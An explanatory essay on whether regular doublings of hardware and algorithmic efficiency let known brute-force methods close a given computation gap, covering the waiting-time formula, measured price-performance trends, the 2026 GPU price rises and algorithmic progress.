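# Will yearly doublings of computing power let today's brute-force methods solve problems that are now just out of reach?

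## The argument and its arithmetic

Computation has become cheaper for as long as people have sold it. The amount a fixed sum buys has grown by a roughly constant percentage each year, so it doubles at roughly regular intervals. The best-known statement of this trend is Moore's law, named after the engineer Gordon Moore, who in 1965 extrapolated the growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The name now covers more than one trend. In the National Research Council's *Computer Science* (2004), Mark Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, distinguished a technologist's version, in which the number of transistors per chip doubles every 18 months, from a popular version, in which computer performance doubles every two years.

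For some problems, people already have a method that would work and lack only the computer time to run it. If the useful computation that a fixed budget buys doubles every year, a problem that needs F times today's computation should become solvable in about log2(F) years, because log2(F) is the number of doublings that multiply a quantity by F. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so a thousandfold gap should close in about ten years.

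The blog post *cracking 1024 bit rsa keys* (2008) makes this argument in nearly its simplest form. An attacker can break RSA, an encryption system, by factoring a very large number into its two primes. The cryptographers Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer had estimated that a special-purpose device costing about $10 million could break a 1,024-bit RSA key in one year. The blogger assumed that the price of computing halves every year and concluded that the same attack would cost about $10,000 ten years later. Hill described the same reasoning among researchers and product designers, who could "ask not whether something will be practical, but when". He made exceptions for problems that no computer can solve and for those whose running time grows exponentially. He also pointed out that well-known successes of faster hardware, such as computer chess and the sequencing of the human genome, had also needed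 tremendous advances in algorithms and software.

### Terms

The forecast requires two numbers. The gap factor, F, is the computation a known method needs to solve a problem, divided by the computation the solver can devote to it today. The doubling time, D, is how long it takes for the useful computation that a fixed budget buys to double.

Useful computing power grows as both hardware and algorithms improve. Hardware improves in price-performance, the operations per second that one dollar of hardware or rental buys. Better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. Forecasters combine the two as effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the factor by which better algorithms reduce the operations needed, relative to a stated baseline. For example, if a new program needs half as many operations as a 2020 program for the same result, a machine running the new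 program delivers twice its physical computation in 2020 terms.

"Brute force" has a strict sense and a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer tries every possibility, which is how Bockholt (2009) defines *exhaustive search* in a dictionary of algorithms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Black (2008), in the same dictionary's entry for *brute force*, uses the broad sense, which covers inefficient algorithms that often, but not always, work through a wide range of candidates. Code-breaking is the clearest example of the strict sense. A cipher with a secret key of n bits has 2^n possible keys, and an attacker who tries them one by one finds the right key, on average, after trying half of them. IEEE's *Brute force attacks* describes a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built for under $250,000 in 1998 and used against the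 Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US government cipher with a 56-bit key. The machine tested more than 88 billion keys per second and found the right one in 56 hours, after trying roughly a quarter of the possible keys.

In the broad sense, brute force means running a known general method with more computation and no new idea. The best-known case for such methods is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the computer scientist Sutton (2019). It argues that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge, ultimately because the cost of computation kept falling. Sutton cites the chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 by massive, deep search. Disappointed rivals called that brute force, although no chess program comes close to examining every possible game. Vice's *200 terabyte proof demonstrates the potential of brute force math* reports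 that the mathematicians Marijn Heule and Oliver Kullmann used the phrase "magical brute force" for SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. The broad sense matters more for forecasting, because few interesting problems can be solved by trying every possibility.

Sutton's history only partly supports the forecast. Several of the winning methods he describes, including learning by self-play and modern deep learning, became effective through research as well as cheaper chips. They are therefore stronger evidence that more computation helps in the long run than that a forecaster can predict when a particular method will succeed without further changes.

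The size of the gap also depends on the method. *Transcomputational Problems* retells an anecdote from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak about his first program. It was meant to find a knight's tour, a route that takes a chess knight to every square of the board once. Wozniak coded a search through all the knight's moves and realised, before running it, that it would take about 10^25 years. After 83 yearly doublings of computing power, the same search would take a year. Better algorithms find a tour in moments on an ordinary computer. A large F may therefore just mean that somebody has picked a poor method.

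### How long the wait is

Suppose a budget buys an amount of computation C today. After t years it buys C × 2^(t/D), because t/D doublings have taken place. The problem needs F × C. The two are equal when 2^(t/D) = F, and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the waiting time:

t = D × log2(F)

If the solver can spend B times as much, the remaining gap shrinks to F/B and the wait falls to D × log2(F/B). The table gives the results for doubling times of one year and 2.3 years. The longer time is about how long AI computing power per dollar has taken to double through hardware improvements alone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the price-performance of AI hardware improves by a factor of 1.35 a year.

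| Gap factor F | Doublings needed | Wait, D = 1 year | Wait, D = 2.3 years | Wait with 10 times the budget, D = 1 year | Wait with 10 times the budget, D = 2.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 7.6 years | none | none |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 years | 22.9 years | 6.6 years | 15.3 years |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 19.9 years | 45.8 years | 16.6 years | 38.2 years |

Estimating F ten times too low leaves out only 3.3 doublings, whatever the size of the gap, but an error in D changes the whole predicted wait in proportion. If the gap is a thousandfold and the true doubling time is 2.3 years, a forecaster who assumes yearly doublings will predict a date 13 years too early. To be that far off through F alone, the forecaster would have to underestimate the gap by a factor of about 8,000.

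Multiplying the budget by ten shortens the wait by 3.3 doubling times, whatever the size of the gap. That is a large part of the wait for a small gap and a minor part for a millionfold gap. The larger budget saves more years when progress is slow, with a saving of 7.6 years at the longer doubling time and 3.3 at the shorter.

All of this applies directly to a fixed instance, meaning one particular problem of set size, such as factoring one 260-digit number. A fixed instance has a single gap factor, F, which shrinks by the same proportion in every doubling time. A problem family is the same kind of problem at every size, such as factoring numbers of any length, so it has no single F. For a family, each doubling increases the size of problem that can be solved, by an amount that depends on how fast the required computation grows with size.

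The same progress can look dramatic or negligible, depending on which of the two views one takes. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. On that assumption, they calculated that the time needed to find a DES key with $10,000 worth of programmable chips would fall from a year and a half in 1995 to less than a week within ten years. Over 20 years, the time to search for a key of fixed length falls by a factor of about 10,000. But each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a designer can cancel those 20 years of progress by making the key about 14 bits longer. Blaze and colleagues made this allowance when they raised their recommended minimum from 75 bits to 90.

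For other families of problems, the computation needed grows more slowly with problem size. Frenkel (2012) points out in *Simulations* that doubling the length of each side of a three-dimensional molecular simulation multiplies the computation by at least eight. Three doublings of computing power can be enough for that.

### Why growth rates add

A yearly doubling does not require hardware to double every year. Let hardware price-performance double every D_hardware years, and let algorithmic progress halve the operations needed every D_algorithms years. After t years the first gain is 2^(t/D_hardware) and the second is 2^(t/D_algorithms). The gains multiply, so their exponents add, and the combined doubling time follows from:

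1/D = 1/D_hardware + 1/D_algorithms

If hardware performance and algorithmic efficiency each double every two years, then 1/D = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and effective compute doubles every year. If hardware takes 2.3 years to double, algorithmic efficiency has to double about every 1.8 years for effective compute to still double every year. With no algorithmic progress, D is 2.3 years.

Forecasters have long used this addition. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes in Commercial Applications* (Lenstra and Verheul, 1999) estimates how long a key must be to stay safe until a given year. It assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years, in line with the US gross national product. For RSA, it also assumes that better algorithms halve the computation needed for an attack every 18 months. Hardware and algorithms together then double an attacker's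 effective computing power every nine months, and growing budgets cut that to a little over eight. For ciphers such as DES, the paper assumes no substantial progress in algorithms, which leaves a doubling time of nearly 16 months. An attacker with the same money and chips therefore advances almost twice as fast against RSA as against these ciphers.

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) estimated that hardware price-performance doubles every 2.46 years. They combined this with an earlier finding that algorithmic efficiency in computer vision had improved 44-fold in seven years. Together, the two rates imply that effective compute for AI training doubles about every ten months. Epoch AI later estimated that algorithms for language models improve threefold a year. Combined with a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in hardware, this means effective compute grows about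 fourfold a year, doubling every six months.

These figures are for training neural networks and cannot be applied to factoring or molecular simulation. They also leave out spending, which Sevilla and colleagues found was growing faster than either hardware or algorithms were improving. Rising spending shortens the wait, but only while someone is willing to pay more each year.

### When waiting beats starting now

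The waiting-time formula gives the date on which a calculation becomes feasible, but not when to start it. Someone who starts a very long calculation today may finish later than someone who waits years and then buys a faster machine. One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* traces this reasoning to interstellar travel, where later, faster rockets would overtake a crew that set out for Barnard's Star too early.

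Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out the case for computing. The five astronomers at the University of Arizona wrote it partly as a joke (a footnote records that the paper took two days), but the mathematics is sound. Let R be the time the calculation would take on a machine bought today, and let s be the time the researcher waits before buying. The machine bought later is faster by a factor of 2^(s/D), so the total time from now to the answer is:

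s + R × 2^(−s/D)

The first term rises as the researcher waits, and the second falls. At the beginning, each extra day of waiting delays the start by one day and shortens the running time by R × ln 2/D days, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Waiting leads to an earlier finish only if R is greater than D/ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times. For a doubling time of 18 months, the threshold is 26 months, and any shorter calculation will finish soonest if it starts immediately.

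For a longer calculation, the best time to start is when another day of waiting would save exactly one day of running. Setting the derivative of the total time to zero gives a wait of D × log2(R × ln 2/D). After that wait, the calculation takes exactly D/ln 2 to run, however long it would have taken at the outset. With an 18-month doubling time, every calculation above the threshold should therefore take 26 months to run once it starts.

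Near the threshold, waiting saves little. In an example from Gottbrath and colleagues, a calculation would take 41.2 months on a current machine. The best plan is to wait a year and then compute for 26 months, which saves 3.25 months. For a calculation far beyond today's means, waiting saves nearly all of the time. If a run would take 1,000 years today and computing power doubles every year, the best plan is to wait about 9.4 years and compute for a little over 1.4, finishing after about 10.9. The simpler rule of waiting until the job fits into one year means a wait of just under ten years and a finish only about a month later. For large gaps, then, using the formula D × log2(F) instead of working out the best time to start delays the finish very little.

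Starting too early delays the result much more than starting too late. In the same example, a team that buys its machine after five years needs 31 years to run the computation and finishes in year 36. A team that waits 12 years finishes about three months after it starts. If the forecast is right, teams should wait years before starting, so a long period in which nobody attempts a problem is consistent with it.

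Frenkel, a chemist at Cambridge, framed the same calculation as a race between a group that starts now and a competitor that waits. He got the same threshold, 2.17 years, and advised against buying a computer for a calculation that would take several years. Some researchers have checked their own plans against the rule. *Computational Asteroseismology* describes a parallel computer built to study pulsating stars. Processor speeds had quadrupled soon after the computer was finished, but the project's calculations took less time than the threshold of Gottbrath and colleagues, so the team had been right to start without delay.

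The rule assumes that the buyer keeps one machine to the end, which Frenkel himself called somewhat unrealistic. Sevilla and colleagues dropped that assumption and considered an AI developer with a fixed deadline who wants the most computation per dollar. They found that the best training run lasts D/ln 2, the same quantity as before. With hardware progress alone, that is about 3.6 years. Adding algorithmic progress shortens it to 1.2 years, and using Epoch AI's newer rates shortens it to 8.6 months. Rising budgets give the developer a further reason to delay, unless new chips can be added in the middle of a run. A developer who can rent any number of chips should wait until close to the deadline and then use a very large number for a short time, to the extent that the work can be divided among them.

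Developers do not seem to reason this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post based on work done in 2023, examined 95 training runs and found that the average run used chips about two and a half years out of date, with roughly half the computation per dollar of the best available. New chips also arrive in jumps every one to two years, so a short delay often gains nothing, and a company can reuse its chips when a run ends. The longest run in the data lasted six months, within most of the limits that Sevilla and colleagues had calculated. The rule works better as an upper limit on sensible run lengths than as a description of how developers choose them.

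*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) presents a related result from an economic model of how firms adopt AI. Faster expected progress can make a full commitment today less attractive than waiting. The effect is weaker when the system a firm installs now will absorb most of the later improvements, much as the case for waiting is weaker when a researcher can upgrade a machine partway through a calculation.

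### What the argument takes for granted

The arithmetic is correct, so any failure of the forecast has to come from its premises. There are five.

A thousandfold gap closes in ten years only if computing power doubles every year throughout. Frenkel noted that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Hill was optimistic about the decade after 2004 but expected the doubling time of conventional chips to lengthen and the doubling eventually to stop. If the doubling time goes from one year to two after the first five years, the same gap takes 15 years to close. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. In its mostly illustrative scenario, systems that complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate arrive in 2033 instead of 2029 because computing power grows more slowly.

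The gains must also speed up the method in question. In Frenkel's own field, molecular simulation, the core algorithms have barely changed since they were first written, so a specialist in the 1960s could have used Moore's law to predict fairly accurately the size of the systems simulated in 2012. But the specialist could not have foreseen the new tools for studying rare events or quantum systems. Many improvements in algorithms make new kinds of calculation possible without speeding up old ones, so a forecaster who counts them in D for an old method will predict too early a date.

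A third premise is that the work can be split, since buying twice as many processors helps only if they can share the job. Searching for a key is ideal for this. Blaze and colleagues observed that doubling the hardware halves the search time, without limit. But a second machine doesn't speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before.

The amount of computation required also has to be known and fixed. The $10 million device behind the RSA forecast of 2008 was hypothetical, so any errors in the estimate carried over into the forecast. For a problem that nobody has solved by any method, F may be little better than a guess. The amount required may also change, as it does when the owner of a secret switches to a longer key.

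Finally, the argument assumes that more computation will lead to the answer. This is certain in a search for a key, because the right key is on the list and the attacker will recognise it. Most problems come with no such guarantee. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, an essay on AI forecasting, isolates this premise with a thought experiment about what people could build with the algorithms and ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more computation. A trillionfold increase is 40 doublings, which the formula converts into 40 years at one doubling a year, but the formula can't show whether transformative AI would result. The essayist considers that question the most important point of disagreement about when such AI will arrive.

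## How fast computation gets cheaper

Moore's law, which forecasters often cite as evidence that computing power will keep doubling, describes transistor counts, whereas the waiting-time formula uses price-performance. Extra transistors improve price-performance only if engineers can turn them into arithmetic that a program can use and the chip's price rises more slowly than its speed. The popular claim that computing performance doubles every 18 months fitted microprocessors fairly well for several decades, but Moore never made it.

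Two chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, show that performance can grow much faster than performance per dollar. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300, which went on sale in 2025, has roughly 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. Performance therefore doubled about every 14 months, while performance per dollar rose 37-fold, doubling about every 21 months. A thousandfold gap would close in about 12 years at the first rate and 17 at the second.

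### Measured rates

The longest record comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. He judged machines by the work they performed rather than by their components. He found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard used. Those factors equal about 41 and 46 doublings, so the choice of standard changes the average doubling time by only about an eighth.

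Nearly all the improvement came after a break in the trend around the Second World War. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), an earlier version of the study, Nordhaus put the gain in the century before the war at perhaps tenfold. From 1940 to 2001, computer power grew by an average of 55% a year, doubling every 1.6 years. Growth was faster towards the end of that period. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, Nordhaus's data correspond to a tenfold improvement every four years in the 1980s and 1990s, or a doubling every 1.2 years.

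Some figures come closer to yearly doubling. HumanProgress, a website about long-run improvements in living standards, tracks the cost of hardware that can perform a billion arithmetic operations per second. In 2018 dollars, that cost fell from $46.4 million in 1984 to $956 in 2000, so computing power per dollar doubled between 15 and 16 times in 16 years. But the 1984 price is probably for a supercomputer and the 2000 price for cheap mass-produced parts, so some of the fall may come from comparing different kinds of machine.

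Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the record to more recent years and included cloud computing and new types of chip. They found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s.

Epoch AI has data on 24 AI chip models sold from 2023 through 2025. For each quarter, it divided the total peak performance of all the chips sold by their total cost, so chips that sold more count for more. The fitted trend shows performance per dollar improving by 49% a year after inflation, or doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. The 2.3-year doubling time used earlier for AI hardware is at the slow end of that interval.

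The estimate covers only three years, and most of the gain came in one burst. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled over a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate therefore depends heavily on when buyers made that one switch, and comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. Comparing the P100 with the GB300 covers a longer period, nine years, and gives 49% a year, but it uses only two chips.

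| Record | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Wait for a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1940–2001 | 55% | 1.6 years | 16 years |
| Nordhaus's data, as read by AI Impacts | 1980s and 1990s | 78% | 1.2 years | 12 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3) | 17 years (14 to 23) |

Hardware price-performance has doubled in some years, but neither Nordhaus nor Epoch AI found that rate over a longer period. Sustained yearly doublings would also require gains from another source, such as more efficient algorithms. If hardware price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, algorithmic efficiency must double about every 2.4 years for effective compute to double every year.

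Even the 1.7-year figure may not apply to a particular program. Epoch AI based the figure on chipmakers' listed peak speeds and the price of the chip alone, excluding the rest of the server and electricity. Many programs run well below peak speed because the chip must wait for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 index that accounts for memory and the links between chips when comparing hardware for running AI models.

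### Lower precision and larger budgets

Chips can also become faster by doing less exact arithmetic. A chip can usually perform more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. To keep old and new chips comparable, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures them all at 32 bits, a precision of about seven significant digits. Epoch AI instead multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision therefore scores the same, so the 49% a year excludes this kind of gain.

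Whether a forecaster should count the speedup from lower-precision numbers depends on the method. Neural networks often work well with imprecise numbers, so a developer who switches from 16 bits to 8 may double the speed. A physical simulation that needs 32-bit numbers does not benefit from a faster 8-bit mode. The speedup is also limited, because there are only three halvings between 32 bits and 4. If each one doubles the speed, they supply three of the ten doublings needed to close a thousandfold gap.

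Larger budgets matter far more in AI. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. The computation that each dollar buys has therefore grown 1.43-fold a year (5 ÷ 3.5), close to the 1.49-fold that Epoch AI measured for chips. Higher spending accounts for 1.8 of the roughly 2.3 doublings in training compute each year.

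If budgets stopped growing, the doubling time for training compute would lengthen from five months to nearly two years. A developer who needed a thousand times more computation would then wait about 19 years instead of a little over four. A forecaster who mistakes growth in training compute for falling computing prices will therefore predict a date that is far too early for anyone with a fixed budget.

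Spending on training probably cannot keep growing at this rate for long. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so the share of the world's chips needed for the largest training runs doubles every year, unless the runs become longer. At that rate, the largest run would go from needing 1% of all AI chips to needing all of them in less than seven years.

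Epoch AI expects this limit to affect the leading developers within a few years. Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to expand faster than the world's supply of AI chips because most of the chips are still in other hands. Once the two companies use a much larger share, their growth will depend on how many chips the industry makes. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so faster production would require dramatic economic changes. Westenberg reports in *Is Compute the New Oil?* that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025. That is a 1.7-fold increase, much less than the 3.5-fold a year by which the cost of training grows.

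### The price rises of 2026

Epoch AI's data on chip purchases end in December 2025, shortly before prices began to rise. Until then, a given chip had become cheaper to rent as newer ones arrived. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis publishes a price history for Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, alongside its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The typical rent under a one-year contract fell from $2.65–3.30 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $1.45–1.95 in October 2025, then rose to $2.10–2.70 by April 2026.

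SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that rental prices rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35. By then, every type of chip rented by the hour was sold out. Demand had grown quickly, partly because of AI agents that carry out long, multi-step tasks. Memory had also become scarce. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the increase in component costs, and some operators delayed or abandoned new installations, which left fewer chips to rent.

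Prices kept rising later in the year. The news site Semafor reported that the rent for a Blackwell chip had doubled since February and that the rent for an H100 had risen 63% in a month, according to Ornn, a startup that collects computing prices. In September, the cloud company Nebius announced its second increase in three months, raising rents by 17% to 21% for selected Nvidia chips and by about 41% for memory (Gopal and Jayaprakash, *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*).

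Buyers also paid more. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell card cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and $16,000 in 2026, according to The New Indian Express. In November, Al Bayan's *ارتفاع كبير في أسعار خوادم الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("Sharp rise in AI server prices") reported that Dell, Lenovo and other manufacturers were raising prices months after customers signed contracts. One source put the increase at 20% to 30% or more for servers with AI chips.

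The percentages in press reports differ widely, partly because they cover different chips, dates and kinds of rental.

| Price measured | Chip | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts, SemiAnalysis | H100 | October 2025 to March 2026 | +38% |
| Composite index, SemiAnalysis | H100 | January to March 2026 | −1% |
| Silicon Data index | H100 | January to August 2026 | up to about +50% |
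| Silicon Data index | B200 (Blackwell) | January to August 2026 | about +10% to +20% |
| Ornn data, two press accounts | H100 | since January 2026 | +35% or +54% |
| Ornn data, two press accounts | B200 (Blackwell) | since January 2026 | +111% or +120% |

The Silicon Data figures come from a Russian article, *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) ("What GPU depreciation?"). The size of the price rise depends on the starting date, because spot prices fell before they rose. Another Russian article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) ("AI brings old Nvidia graphics cards back into service"), reports that the H100's price dropped to about 23% below its January level, then rose to 54% above it, double its lowest point.

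Measured prices also depend on the kind of rental. Most of the market is contracts of six months or longer, at privately negotiated prices. For short rentals, a provider often keeps the posted price fixed for months and runs out of chips, which helps explain why SemiAnalysis's composite index barely moved while contract prices climbed. Ornn and Silicon Data cannot see the largest companies' contracts and rely on spot prices from smaller clouds, which Semafor describes as more volatile. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* confirms that Silicon Data's indexes cover hourly rentals outside the largest clouds. In mid-October, customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In November, AIMultiple found a median posted price of $3.92, but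 one provider offered the same chip for $1.79.

The two accounts of Ornn's data, both based on the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, remain hard to reconcile. The second Russian article reports that rents have risen since 1 January by between 9% for the A100, an older chip, and 143% for the H200, a later version of the H100. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives the H200's rise as 160%, and gives 9% to 143% as how far rents stood above the level they would have reached if each chip had lost value evenly over six years. These figures conflict if the depreciation line starts at the January price and slopes down, because a rent that has risen 160% must then be more than 160% above the line.

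The contract price is the better guide for a long calculation, since most long rentals use contracts. The contract data and the two startups' indexes all suggest that H100 prices rose by roughly 35% to 55%. The size of the increase for Blackwell chips is much less certain.

### What a price rise does to the wait

If the price of renting computation rises by a factor of P, the same money buys 1/P as much, so the gap grows from F to F × P. The wait grows by D × log2(P), to D × log2(F × P).

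The price of a one-year H100 contract rose by a factor of 1.38 between October 2025 and March 2026. If computing power per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, that increase adds about nine and a half months to the wait. A forecast made in October would also have included five months of price declines that didn't happen, so the predicted date moves back by more than 14 months in total. This assumes that prices resume falling at the old rate from their March level. If they later drop back to the old trend line, the delay disappears.

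Renters who can switch to another chip may lose less, because the wait depends on the cheapest suitable computation available. Those who already own their chips lose nothing until they need more. As long as rents are rising, renters can't save money by delaying a calculation, because it will cost more next month. The price of chips is only one part of the price of AI. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year.

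### What could end the trend

Shortages are the most immediate threat to the fall in computing prices. The research firm TrendForce expects memory to remain scarce through 2027, and The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that analysts at Bank of America expect demand for computing to exceed supply until at least 2029. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, names processor chips, memory and electricity as the main bottlenecks. He expects the tightest limit by 2030 to be the supply of machines from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the equipment for printing the most advanced chips. New factories can eventually relieve a shortage, so shortages may delay the fall in prices for several years without ending it.

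The largest AI data centres are approaching one gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and Epoch AI estimates that a site of that size takes about two years to build. Semafor counts power among the industry's real bottlenecks, while Patel does not think it will hold back growth in the United States. Electricity also adds to the cost of each operation. If chip prices fall faster than the energy used per operation, electricity makes up a growing share of the total cost, and a measure that covers only the purchase price will overstate how fast computation gets cheaper.

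Physical limits are permanent but further away. A transistor cannot be smaller than a few atoms, and a conventional computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit of information. Present chips use far more energy than that minimum, and long before they reach it, engineers may find that making transistors even smaller costs more than it saves. Shrinking transistors has already stopped making a single processor much faster, so designers now use most of the extra transistors to do more work in parallel.

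A buyer gains from switching to specialised chips only once, though people often argue that such chips can continue the trend after general-purpose ones slow down. Google's TPU v6e, a chip built for neural networks, delivers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold in late 2025. That equals 1.4 doublings, or a little over two years of ordinary progress. Part of this advantage reflects profit margins, because Epoch AI priced the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's high profit margin.

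A specialised chip also helps only with the work it was designed for. A chip for neural networks may do little for a problem that needs other operations, and the market for a chip suited to that problem might be too small to pay for its design. Within AI, specialised hardware has kept price-performance doubling about as fast as Nordhaus found for 1940 to 2001. Coyle and Hampton found a slowdown in computing more broadly, even though their estimates included new types of chip.

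## What better algorithms add

Hardware alone has not doubled computing power every year, so the ten-year forecast needs better algorithms to make up the difference. Some algorithms have improved many times faster than hardware, but *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) surveyed 113 families of algorithms from computer-science textbooks and found that about half had improved little or not at all since their discovery. The gains also differ in kind, and only one kind has the same effect as a faster chip.

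### Three kinds of gain

A constant-factor saving cuts the work by the same proportion whatever the size of the problem. If a programmer reduces the operations needed to process n items from n² to n²/4, the program runs four times faster whether it processes a thousand items or a billion. That speedup equals two doublings of computing power, and a steady series of such savings shortens D just as better hardware does.

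An algorithm whose operation count grows more slowly with problem size saves more on larger problems. Suppose a new algorithm needs n × log2(n) operations instead of n². For 1,000 items, the work falls from a million operations to about 10,000, a gain equal to 6.6 doublings of computing power. For a million items, it falls from a trillion operations to about 20 million, equal to 15.6 doublings. A forecaster therefore has to calculate the gain for the problem in question.

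A new method can make the old estimate of F irrelevant. Suppose the only known way to solve a problem is to try 2^n combinations, and then someone finds a method that takes n³ steps. When n is 10, the two methods take about the same number of steps. When n is 60, the old one takes about 10^18 steps and the new one takes 216,000, a difference equivalent to 42 doublings of computing power. Sherry and Thompson give the real example of arranging data in a search tree so that lookups are as fast as possible on average. The naive approach takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method in which the number of steps grows with the cube of the problem size, and in the same year Hu and Tucker published one in which it grows only as n × log(n).

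Many constant-factor savings come from rewriting a program without changing the calculation. In *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, an MIT lecture, Schardl (2023) gives timings for multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers. A simple Python program took nearly six hours. The same procedure took 19 minutes in C. Reordering the loops cut that to three minutes, and better compiler settings cut it to 55 seconds. The final version was 385 times faster than the first, equivalent to 8.6 doublings of computing power, with the same arithmetic on the same machine.

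Even then, the program used only 0.3% of the machine's peak speed, so further tuning could have made it up to about 330 times faster. But tuning can't push a program past that peak, and a program that experts have already optimised has little left to gain. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) argues that software, algorithms and chip design will have to supply most future improvements as transistors stop shrinking. It also warns that these gains will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and will bring diminishing returns.

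### Which gains a forecast can count

A forecast about today's methods can include constant-factor savings, because the method stays the same. Better growth rates and new methods usually require a new idea, and the argument was supposed to work without one. A forecaster who includes them is instead predicting when people will solve the problem by any method. Lenstra and Verheul made this broader forecast for RSA, assuming that attacks would keep improving, but not for ciphers such as DES.

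A forecast that leaves out new ideas is still useful. If hardware improves as expected and the estimate of F is right, it gives the latest date by which the problem will be solved, because the known method will succeed by then and a new idea can only bring the date forward.

Forecasters usually make a best guess by averaging past breakthroughs into a yearly rate and adding it to the hardware rate. This is risky for a single problem because Sherry and Thompson found that hardware improved smoothly while algorithms improved in large, infrequent steps. Suppose that hardware doubles every two years and that a thousandfold breakthrough arrives at random, once every 20 years on average. Breakthroughs then add an average of half a doubling a year, as much as hardware does, and the combined rate would close a thousandfold gap in ten years. But the chance of a breakthrough within ten years is only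 39%. The median wait is about 14 years, and there is a 37% chance that no breakthrough comes within the 20 years hardware would need to close the gap alone.

### Measured rates across computing

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) collected records for logic problems, board games, factoring, physics simulation, industrial planning and machine learning. It found that algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware. If that ratio applies to doublings, and hardware doubles every 1.7 years, the combined doubling time is 10 to 14 months. A thousandfold gap would then close in 8.5 to 11.3 years, which is near the ten years in the original argument.

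The individual records vary much more than this. Chess programs gained around 50 Elo rating points a year for four decades, about half of it from better hardware. Programs for mixed-integer programming, a kind of planning problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers, roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware. In SAT solver competitions, performance rose by only 5% to 15% a year, which means it doubled every 5 to 14 years.

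Grace warned that people tend to notice and measure problems where progress has been fast. The effect appears in her own data, where SAT solvers appeared to improve much faster in studies that chose their test problems afterwards than in competitions. She therefore advised treating many of the estimates as optimistic.

Sherry and Thompson reduced this bias by taking their algorithms from 57 textbooks, whether or not the algorithms had improved, and using more than 1,100 research papers to trace each family's history. They counted an improvement only if it made the worst-case work grow more slowly with problem size. The table gives their results for three problem sizes. The last two columns convert the median rates into doubling times and into waits for a thousandfold gap, assuming that hardware doubles every 1.7 years.

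| Problem size (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year | Doubling time from algorithms | Wait for a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% | 11.9 years | 14.8 years |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 5.0 years | 12.6 years |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 2.8 years | 10.6 years |

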